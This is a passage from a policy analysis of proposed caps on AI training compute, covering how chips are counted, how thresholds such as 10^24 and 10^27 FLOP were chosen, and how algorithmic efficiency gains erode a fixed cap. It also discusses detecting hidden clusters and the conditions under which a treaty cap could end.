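| Ownership of the chips | 3.0 million | 0.1 million | 0 | Cloud company |
| Use of the chips | 1.0 million | 1.6 million | 0 | Nobody |
| Control, with shareholdings counted from 50% | 1.5 million | 1.6 million | 0 | Nobody |
| Control, with shareholdings counted from 25% | 1.5 million | 1.6 million | 3.1 million | Investor |

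Each row applies a different rule to the same arrangement of chips. Each rule also has its own loophole. Under an ownership rule, the cloud company could sell 1 million chips to a leasing firm and rent them back. If only use counted, a developer near the limit could let the cloud company offer the developer's model as a service. An investor could avoid the 25 percent rule by selling shares until it held 24 percent.

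The real industry looks much like this example. An ownership cap would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, since both rent nearly all their compute. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but Google DeepMind used only about a third of that number. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with chips and hold stakes in it. Competitors also rent to each other. Josh You reports that xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

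A count also depends on dates and accounting rules. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million were in operation, because installation takes time. The difference is about as large as everything DeepMind was using. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on hardware that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves this hardware out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not pay for it, but counts the hardware for similar services in Anthropic's total because Anthropic does. If a legal cap used the same rule, companies could change their totals by rewriting their contracts to change who pays.

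Use is probably the best starting point for a cap meant to prevent dangerous training, because the developer running the job creates the risk. Control matters more for a cap meant to limit concentrated power, because a cloud company that can cut off a developer has influence over chips it never uses. A cautious legislator could count each chip towards everyone who owns, controls or uses it. Banking and broadcasting regulators have long experience with such rules. In the example, counting this way would put both the cloud company and the investor over the limit. The totals would then add up to more than all the chips in existence, which is tolerable for a fixed cap but awkward for a share cap. It might also discourage cloud companies from renting to small customers, who have few other ways to get advanced chips.

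Cross-border computing complicates national caps. A data centre in Malaysia could belong to an American company and run jobs for a Chinese customer, and a treaty would need a rule for which country's quota those jobs count against.

### Small holders and consumer hardware

Any cap on hardware needs a minimum threshold if it is to leave hobbyists alone. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because very few individuals own that much. People with less would not have to register anything, but governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice if someone was assembling a larger cluster from loose chips. Enforcement was another reason not to set the threshold lower, as Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

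A law that counted only data-centre chips towards a cap would miss gaming chips that can also be used for AI. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that some gaming chips suit heavy AI workloads and are largely exempt from American export controls. MIRI's draft covers any hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI and measures it by speed, so a room full of fast gaming cards could exceed its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on enforcement do not extend to consumer chips, which they leave out of their analysis.

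Training a frontier model on phones and laptops is a more remote concern. Astral Codex Ten explains that many small chips working together lose much of their nominal speed to communication delays and memory limits. Plan A estimates that training one such model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. The essay argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly recruit that many.

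That argument is much weaker under a low cap. If the estimate refers to a run of about 10^27 FLOP, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 would be a thousandth of the size. If the number of devices fell in proportion, it would need 0.005 to 0.01 percent of the world's devices, or hundreds of thousands. The largest decentralised run so far is also about a thousandth of frontier scale, although it used AI chips. Consumer hardware, a minor problem for a ban at 10^27, is therefore a serious one at 10^24.

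Under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade for consumer chips, redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both. In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a fixed number of permits, which companies buy and sell. If governments did both, manufacturers would need permits for ordinary chips but could make unlimited numbers of redesigned ones. Buyers would not need a licence, though they might pay more. Astral Codex Ten expects production to double only in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, so the measure is mainly a precaution in case AI causes an economic boom.

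Plan A would also use compute permits more widely and spend the proceeds on a citizens' dividend, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes permits for the compute that companies use to run their models, to cut emissions and let academics and smaller firms profit from efficiency. As with a production cap, a rich company could buy most of the permits unless the law also limited how many each buyer could have. This matters less for consumer chips, because the concern in Plan A is that a huge supply would let someone gather enough devices for a secret training run.

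Redesigning the chips may be harder than issuing permits. Keep the Future Human notes that most modern phones and some laptops already contain security hardware that accepts only approved operating system software. But a chip could not easily distinguish training from a video game or a chatbot running on the owner's laptop, since all three use much of the same arithmetic. Manufacturers might do better to limit how quickly consumer chips can exchange data with other machines. Large training runs need fast data exchange, but most phone owners would rarely miss it.

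## How have the numbers been chosen?

Proposals cap training compute as a substitute for limiting what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that finding out afterwards may be too late, because a dangerous model might be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate against the chips. But compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, calls it a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk".

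Experts have not settled on how to turn a concern about capabilities into a FLOP threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) measured how far experts agreed with 98 statements. They generally thought that several groups should have a say in setting thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but they were divided on the role of training compute and on exactly how to set the levels.

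### Staying below models that already exist

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is based mainly on the training compute of existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues put their limit slightly below that. They did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the training methods of the time, but they wanted a buffer in case the methods improved.

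MIRI defends the low number by pointing out that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be getting close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

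The buffer is thin when measured against DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. After one year at that rate, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3. After two years, it would match a 2025 run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B needed. The buffer looks much larger against Grok 4, whose training took about 500 times the limit. At that rate, efficiency gains would take five to six years to close the gap.

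The cap therefore depends on which model is used as the reference point and on when the cap is set. Someone using the same method in late 2026 could point out that runs of about 10^27 FLOP have not caused a catastrophe either, and set the cap a thousand times higher than MIRI did. If every uneventful release justified a higher cap, the cap would keep rising until a release went badly. MIRI guards against this by deliberately setting its cap well below the frontier, but how far below is a matter of judgement.

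The evidence that existing models are safe has gaps. According to MIRI, tests often fail to draw out everything a model can do, correspond poorly to real use, and do not cover broader interactions with AIs. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods and data that existed before the agreement. Setting a lower level of 10^22 FLOP, above which inspectors would monitor training, is a further gamble that illegal research would not make even such small runs dangerous.

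The level also depends on what a government wants to prevent. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might set the cap so low that no new model surpassed the existing ones, since even small improvements could affect employment. MIRI itself wants to prevent superintelligence, which is presumably some way beyond today's models. It still proposes a cap below the frontier because it does not know how far beyond them superintelligence is.

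### Estimating where danger begins

Ideally, a regulator would find the amount of compute at which a dangerous ability appears and set the cap below it. The obvious tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts the cross-entropy loss of a larger one. This loss measures how badly the model guesses the next word in a text.

MIRI explains why scaling laws do not yet lead to a cap. The loss they predict means little by itself, so researchers have to connect it to an ability that matters. One approach estimates how much text a judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. Another connects the loss, or the compute itself, to scores on benchmark tests, but this works only if the tests reflect real work, and few do. Scaling laws also depend on training methods and data quality staying the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions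 might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement. Governments would then have to choose the first cap before they had their best estimate of the dangerous level.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, does not come from such an estimate. According to a footnote in *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre chose the number because it exceeded the compute used to train any AI system by then, and a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify raising or lowering it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put the training compute of leading models at between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the cap left room for runs 10 to 100 times larger.

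Aguirre's cap is also anchored to existing models, but it is set some way above them. The essay's case for safety does not extend to models at the cap. Aguirre argues that AI systems are "probably manageable" as long as they stay comparable to the best of early 2025, but a model trained with ten times as much compute might not be comparable. However, Aguirre calls the cap a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and relies on licensing and strict legal liability to deal with dangerous systems below it.

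Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for an AI system in operation has several possible origins, including a comparison with human thought. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. A competent person solves one in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s to match that speed. A limit at that level would hold the most compute-intensive reasoning of early 2025 to roughly human speed.

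But 10^20 FLOP/s is also the speed at which hardware reaches 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Aguirre's proposed reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have the same ratio, and a footnote explains that a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in several months. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already imposed reporting duties on single data centres with fast internal networks and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The stated rationale for Aguirre's caps is only that compute is a rough proxy for capability that regulators can measure and verify, so the link to human speed is plausible but not documented.

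Human speed would be an imprecise standard in any case. Aguirre's ranges for o3 allow results from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching the pace at which a person processes ordinary text, without long reasoning, takes only about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, so a system running at the limit could handle as much text as 10,000 to 100,000 people. More efficient models would raise that number. Aguirre calculates about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the original GPT-4 and cites 3 × 10^14 for a later model of similar quality.

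### Working back from what inspectors can find

A government could instead set the cap by estimating how large a cluster someone could hide and how much training it could do before anyone noticed. Someone determined to cheat could exceed a cap below that amount without being caught, so it would bind only honest developers.

MIRI's hardware limit and its monitoring level fit together in this way. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. A cluster of 16, the largest that could stay outside monitored sites, would then manage:

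16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, the times rise to 18 days and five years. MIRI calls a two-year run unprecedentedly long and thinks someone might detect it.

Detection was not MIRI's main reason for either number, though. It concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 chips, and says it gave this little weight. It chose 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists are unlikely to cross that level by accident and models trained at that scale have so far seemed innocuous. Scher and colleagues add that monitoring runs above that level would let inspectors see whether training methods were improving despite the ban on research.

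If detection really did decide the matter, the caps would be much higher. The table uses the same assumptions about the chips.

| Largest cluster that could stay hidden | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 100 H100s | 9 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 H100s | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100s | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s | 9 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

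Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If smaller sites could stay hidden for a year, the lowest cap that foreign governments could enforce this way would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times MIRI's limit.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's explanation argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. The commenter thought it possible to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. Policing computation on that scale would be impractical, so a sensible plan should not depend on it. This is a good argument against very low caps, but an enforceable cap may still be too high to be safe. If a dangerous ability appears at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors could enforce a cap of 3 × 10^26 perfectly and still fail to prevent it.

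Inspectors' powers also affect what they can find. Within its own borders, a government can require owners to report their chips, go through sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that an agreement might match this capacity by requiring declarations in stages. States could declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. The disadvantage is that staging would give a state more time to hide chips.

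Arms control offers a precedent for basing limits on what can be detected. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests, because the parties would have had trouble detecting them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons.

### Choosing a delay and solving for the cap

A government might also start with the time it wants to gain. It would need an estimate of the dangerous level and of how quickly training methods improve, and could then calculate a cap that should last until the next revision:

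cap = C / (m × g^T)

C is the training compute at which a dangerous ability would appear with today's methods, and m is the safety margin. g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, so g = 3 means the same compute achieves three times as much each year. T is the number of years until governments revise the cap.

If C = 10^27 FLOP, m = 10, g = 3 and T = 4, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^4, or 81, over the four years, and the cap is 10^27 / (10 × 81), or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, and the value of C is little more than a guess. At the end of the period, a run at the cap would achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is a tenth of the dangerous level. The result is close to MIRI's limit only because of the inputs chosen here, since MIRI did not use this calculation.

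Other inputs give very different caps:

| Change to the example | Cap in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Dangerous level of 10^26 instead of 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Dangerous level of 10^28 instead of 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency doubles each year | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Efficiency grows fivefold each year | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Revision after two years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Revision after eight years | 1.5 × 10^22 |
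| No efficiency growth | 10^26 |

A tenfold error in C changes the cap tenfold. Suppose a government sets the cap at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the true dangerous level is 10^26. The safety margin would barely cover the mistake, because a legal run could reach the dangerous level by the end of the fourth year. If the true level is 10^25, a legal run could reach it before the end of the second year.

A margin of ten is therefore small for a quantity as uncertain as C. Suppose a regulator's best guess is 10^28 FLOP, but it thinks the true level is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between 10^25 and 10^31. To keep the chance of setting the cap too high at 5 percent, the regulator would have to start from 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a margin of 500. Four years of threefold annual growth would bring the cap down to about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This example illustrates MIRI's fog argument that a cautious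 cap has to be lower when less is known about the dangerous level.

If a ban on algorithmic research stopped all efficiency growth, a government could allow training runs 81 times larger for the same four years of protection, as the bottom row of the table shows. Without such a ban, efficiency may also grow in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would use up most of a tenfold margin at once.

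The time until revision could also turn out longer than planned. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency's head could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with only the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could block a lasting change. A government that expected deadlock would have to use a larger value of T and therefore accept a lower cap from the start.

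*A Narrow Path* is the plan that most clearly starts from a target delay. Its announcement seeks a response to extinction risk that works "for at least 20 years", but gives no compute figures. The plan's limit of 10^27 FLOP could not last that long by itself if efficiency kept growing threefold a year. Over 20 years, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 3.5 billion, so a fixed cap would last only if reaching the dangerous level with today's methods took at least 3.5 × 10^36 FLOP, even with no safety margin. In the illustrative example, extending the period from four years to 20 would lower the cap to 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about half a minute.

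So the 20 years would have to come from lowering the cap repeatedly, slowing algorithmic progress, or both. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, notably by forbidding AI systems from improving other AI systems. One commenter on the announcement considered this the plan's main weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from finding better algorithms.

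A government can also base a hardware limit on a delay. Suppose it wants an unmonitored cluster to need about 50 years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, even if training methods become ten times as efficient. With 16-bit numbers at half of peak speed, the limit would be about 64 H100s, four times what MIRI would allow. With 8-bit numbers, it would be 32. The 50-year figure is misleading, though, because methods that became three times as efficient each year would use up the tenfold allowance in just over two years.

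### Which caps would forbid existing practice

The largest runs of late 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP, so most of the proposed caps would prohibit training that companies already do.

| Cap in FLOP | Proposed by | Cut from today's largest runs | Models that nobody could legally train again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Bilge, for ordinary companies | 10,000-fold | Those below, and many smaller ones |
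| 10^24 | Miotti; If Anyone Builds It; Scher and colleagues | 1,000-fold | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues, on the stricter reading | 100-fold | GPT-4, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge, for everyone | 40-fold | Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | About none | Possibly Mythos 5 |

Outsiders cannot estimate training compute precisely enough to be sure whether a cap of 10^27 FLOP would forbid any model yet. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just under the cap, and a speculative one for Mythos 5 is just over. The answer could also depend on which compute is counted. Aguirre would limit all the compute behind a model's output, so a developer could keep the training run itself under 10^27 FLOP and still break the rule. There is less doubt about the hardware limit in *A Narrow Path*, which the Colossus 2 data centre would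 exceed about 110 times over at its projected size.

Safety rules don't usually forbid what people already do, but it is not unusual for a treaty to do so. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to give up more than 4,000 warheads. Their draft is less strict in one respect, because developers could keep running models that exceed the limit. But the loss is harder to judge than it was for a navy scrapping a battleship, because nobody can say what a future training run would have been good for.

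### The cost of a low number

A training run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars in 2025, according to MIRI, so some universities and many start-ups could afford one. A ban at that level would stop a lot of work that has nothing to do with superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter who wanted the proposal to succeed warned that policymakers would balk at the number because it is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The commenter suspected that officials had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility rather than on the basis of safety analysis. MIRI agreed that its own post could add something through safety analysis.

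The official figures are a poor guide to where a ban should start. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, treats a threshold as a way to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. Setting that kind of threshold too low means some unnecessary paperwork for developers of harmless models, whereas a ban set too low would stop them from training those models at all. Setting the limit too high is also worse for a ban, at least if the ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe that no later rule could undo.

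MIRI concedes that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", but argues that the draft limits the loss. People could keep using existing models and adapt them within the limit on post-training. The agency could make exceptions for safety evaluations and for narrow products such as self-driving vehicles, and some of these runs could exceed the cap under supervision. Governments could change the numbers during negotiations or later.

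The exceptions would help a company that can describe a narrow product in advance. They would do much less for a researcher who wants to train a general model to find out what it can do, which is the kind of work MIRI wants to stop. Either the United States or China could veto an exception, so a harmless project might also fail because of an unrelated dispute between them. MIRI's case for accepting these losses is strong if the dangerous level could plausibly be near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. If it is closer to 10^30, the world would give up several generations of useful models for protection that a much higher cap could have provided for years.

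## How long would a fixed number hold?

A fixed cap in FLOP loosens as training methods improve. Researchers describe this with "effective compute", which is the FLOP in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap loosens by a factor of M after:

years = ln M / ln g

If the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it will reach a hundred times its original level in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3).

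### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold figure comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and 60-fold by another. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold drop, far above the rate in MIRI's own draft agreement.

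Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and estimated a sixfold gain. Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the published figures, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold. The newest estimate is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four sources and got about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli's main source measures the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, so it is an imperfect guide to a cap on training.

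| Source | Yearly gain | Stated range | Years until a cap loosens 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 5 (2.3 to 11) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

These ranges are so wide because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Many of the trend lines are also based on only a few models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, per year.

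Some of the measured gain also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and researchers count only the small model's compute. This matters more for a low cap than a high one. A ban at the frontier would leave no larger model to learn from, but under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, developers could still use today's much larger models as teachers unless the law also counted the teacher's compute, as Aguirre proposes.

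### Would progress slow if runs stopped growing?

All these rates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. At small scale, they could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest seemed to appear only in larger runs. By their extrapolation, two changes explain 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data.

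If they are right, a hard cap would hold for longer, because developers could not do the large runs in which such methods help most. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws this conclusion from the same results. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold in runs held at 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. At that pace, efficiency under a cap would take about seven years to rise a hundredfold, and Forethought argues that governments would have less need to restrict research.

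The evidence is too thin to base a treaty on. The experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, and the results for larger runs are extrapolated by a factor of 100,000. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments also largely leave out improvements in data and post-training, and capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Developers limited to small runs might also get better at using them, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests academic labs already do.

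Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 points, so a fixed cap would allow a jump of that size roughly every two years. This estimate assumes that methods help equally at every level of compute, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

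### How much compute do new methods need?

A cap might slow improvements in methods if researchers needed a lot of compute to make them. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each series. For each one, Barnett calculated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

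Many of the totals were very small. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed could complete in less than half a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them required many chips. ZeRO, for example, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

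Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on each researcher's total computing. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them. A limit of eight H100s, half of what MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Most of the treaty drafts cap only individual runs, which would restrict this kind of research even less.

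The study leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training methods and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI, so the true compute needs may be much higher than it suggests. They may also be lower, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a cap of 10^24 FLOP might start to slow research by 2028.

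A University of Chicago team is less pessimistic about caps. It reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings are compatible if inventing an idea takes little compute but recognising its importance takes a lot. A cap would then delay the adoption of new methods more than their invention.

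AI systems may also do more of the research themselves. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and it did in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The compute in the model is inference compute, used to run automated researchers, so a cap on training runs would not limit it. There are early signs that AI is speeding up research. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR found in 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping its researchers.

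### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that ten times as much inference can match the effect of three to ten times as much pre-training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times as much inference would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27.

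Such gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, though companies are working to raise the plateau. Cost is also a limit, since the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks if each takes 100 times as much compute. The loophole is therefore impractical for a mass-market product but useful to someone with a few important tasks, such as designing a weapon. The cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year.

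Ord describes a way to make the gains from extra inference permanent. A developer gives a model extra inference, trains a new model to reproduce the better answers without it, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at the board game Go this way. Ord had seen no company do it successfully with language models. If one did, a cap that counted only the final training run would miss most of the compute involved.

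### Could governments wait and impose a cap later?

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that waiting for better evidence about the rate may leave it too late to impose a cap. The paper lists 15 developments that could prevent a cap and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new training paradigms (including heavy use of inference), the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate autonomously.

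The argument depends on training a model taking far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but a few chips can run the trained model. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. A cap imposed after someone had trained a dangerous model would therefore have to cover inference on small clusters everywhere.

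Other developments would be hard but not impossible to undo, such as the spread of untracked chips, better methods for training across many small sites, and society's growing dependence on AI. Barnett sees no reliable warning sign before a point of no return, so he recommends acting early. That reasoning would apply in any year, so it cannot show that a cap is worth imposing now. It is more persuasive for the less burdensome steps the paper recommends, including tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and developing ways to monitor chip use.

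### Keeping the number up to date

Legislators could write reductions into the law from the start. To offset threefold yearly gains, a cap would have to fall by two thirds each year, going from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP in 6.3 years. But legislators would have to guess the rate. If they assumed threefold and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would still loosen a hundredfold in under four years. If methods improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would ban more and more harmless work. With each reduction, smaller clusters, which are harder to find, could also carry out a banned run. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if one consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

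A technical body could adjust the number as evidence arrived, and a bill in California provides for quarterly adjustment. The body could also demand training records that outside researchers never see, which would fill the biggest gap in the estimates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) raises the political objection that governments may weigh the risks differently from an expert council, or be more or less cautious, and may refuse to sign if the council can overrule them. If they keep a veto, the number may not change in time.

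Restricting research would address the cause directly. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers could move to an uncooperative country, governments may not open classified programmes to inspectors, and interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did the research. Monitoring chips would not help much either, because many innovations needed only a few chips.

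A government could instead cap measured capability, without converting from FLOP. It might use a scale like the one built by Ho and colleagues, which gives each model one score based on its results on benchmarks of different difficulty. However, results depend on the prompt, the supporting software and the amount of inference, and a single score hides differences between models. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A cap would also give companies, which now have reason to train for high scores, a reason to make their models look weak. Finke sees no definition of capability levels that would withstand deliberate manipulation, and prefers a compute limit with agreed conditions for relaxing it.

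### Ending a cap

Most proposals treat a cap as temporary, but few explain how governments would decide when to lift it. Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover a country that wants to leave early, and such exits have caused trouble. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

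Finke graded possible conditions for raising or lifting a compute limit by how well they track whether the danger has passed (accuracy) and how much freedom they leave each state (sovereignty).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
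| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted a set of conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. Extraordinary events would allow a state to leave with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest data centre construction to date took. Finke includes this exit mainly in case a country outside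 the agreement starts to catch up, and would drop it if none could.

The cap is most vulnerable at the end of the fifth year, because extending it requires agreement. A government that wanted the cap to lapse could reject every proposed condition. Developers who expected that could spend the final year preparing for larger training runs.

Over five years, a fixed cap would loosen about a hundredfold at Tadepalli's rate and 100,000-fold at Epoch AI's, even if no one formally raised it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute would keep growing during Plan A's five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, even if everyone complied. A country that secretly resumed development would therefore need less time to reach the frozen frontier.

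Finke imagines raising the limit gradually, which would let governments observe the effects of each step. But if Barnett is right that nobody can verify the deletion of a dangerous model, governments could not safely reverse a step that turned out to be too large.

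## What would a limit on each company's research computing do?

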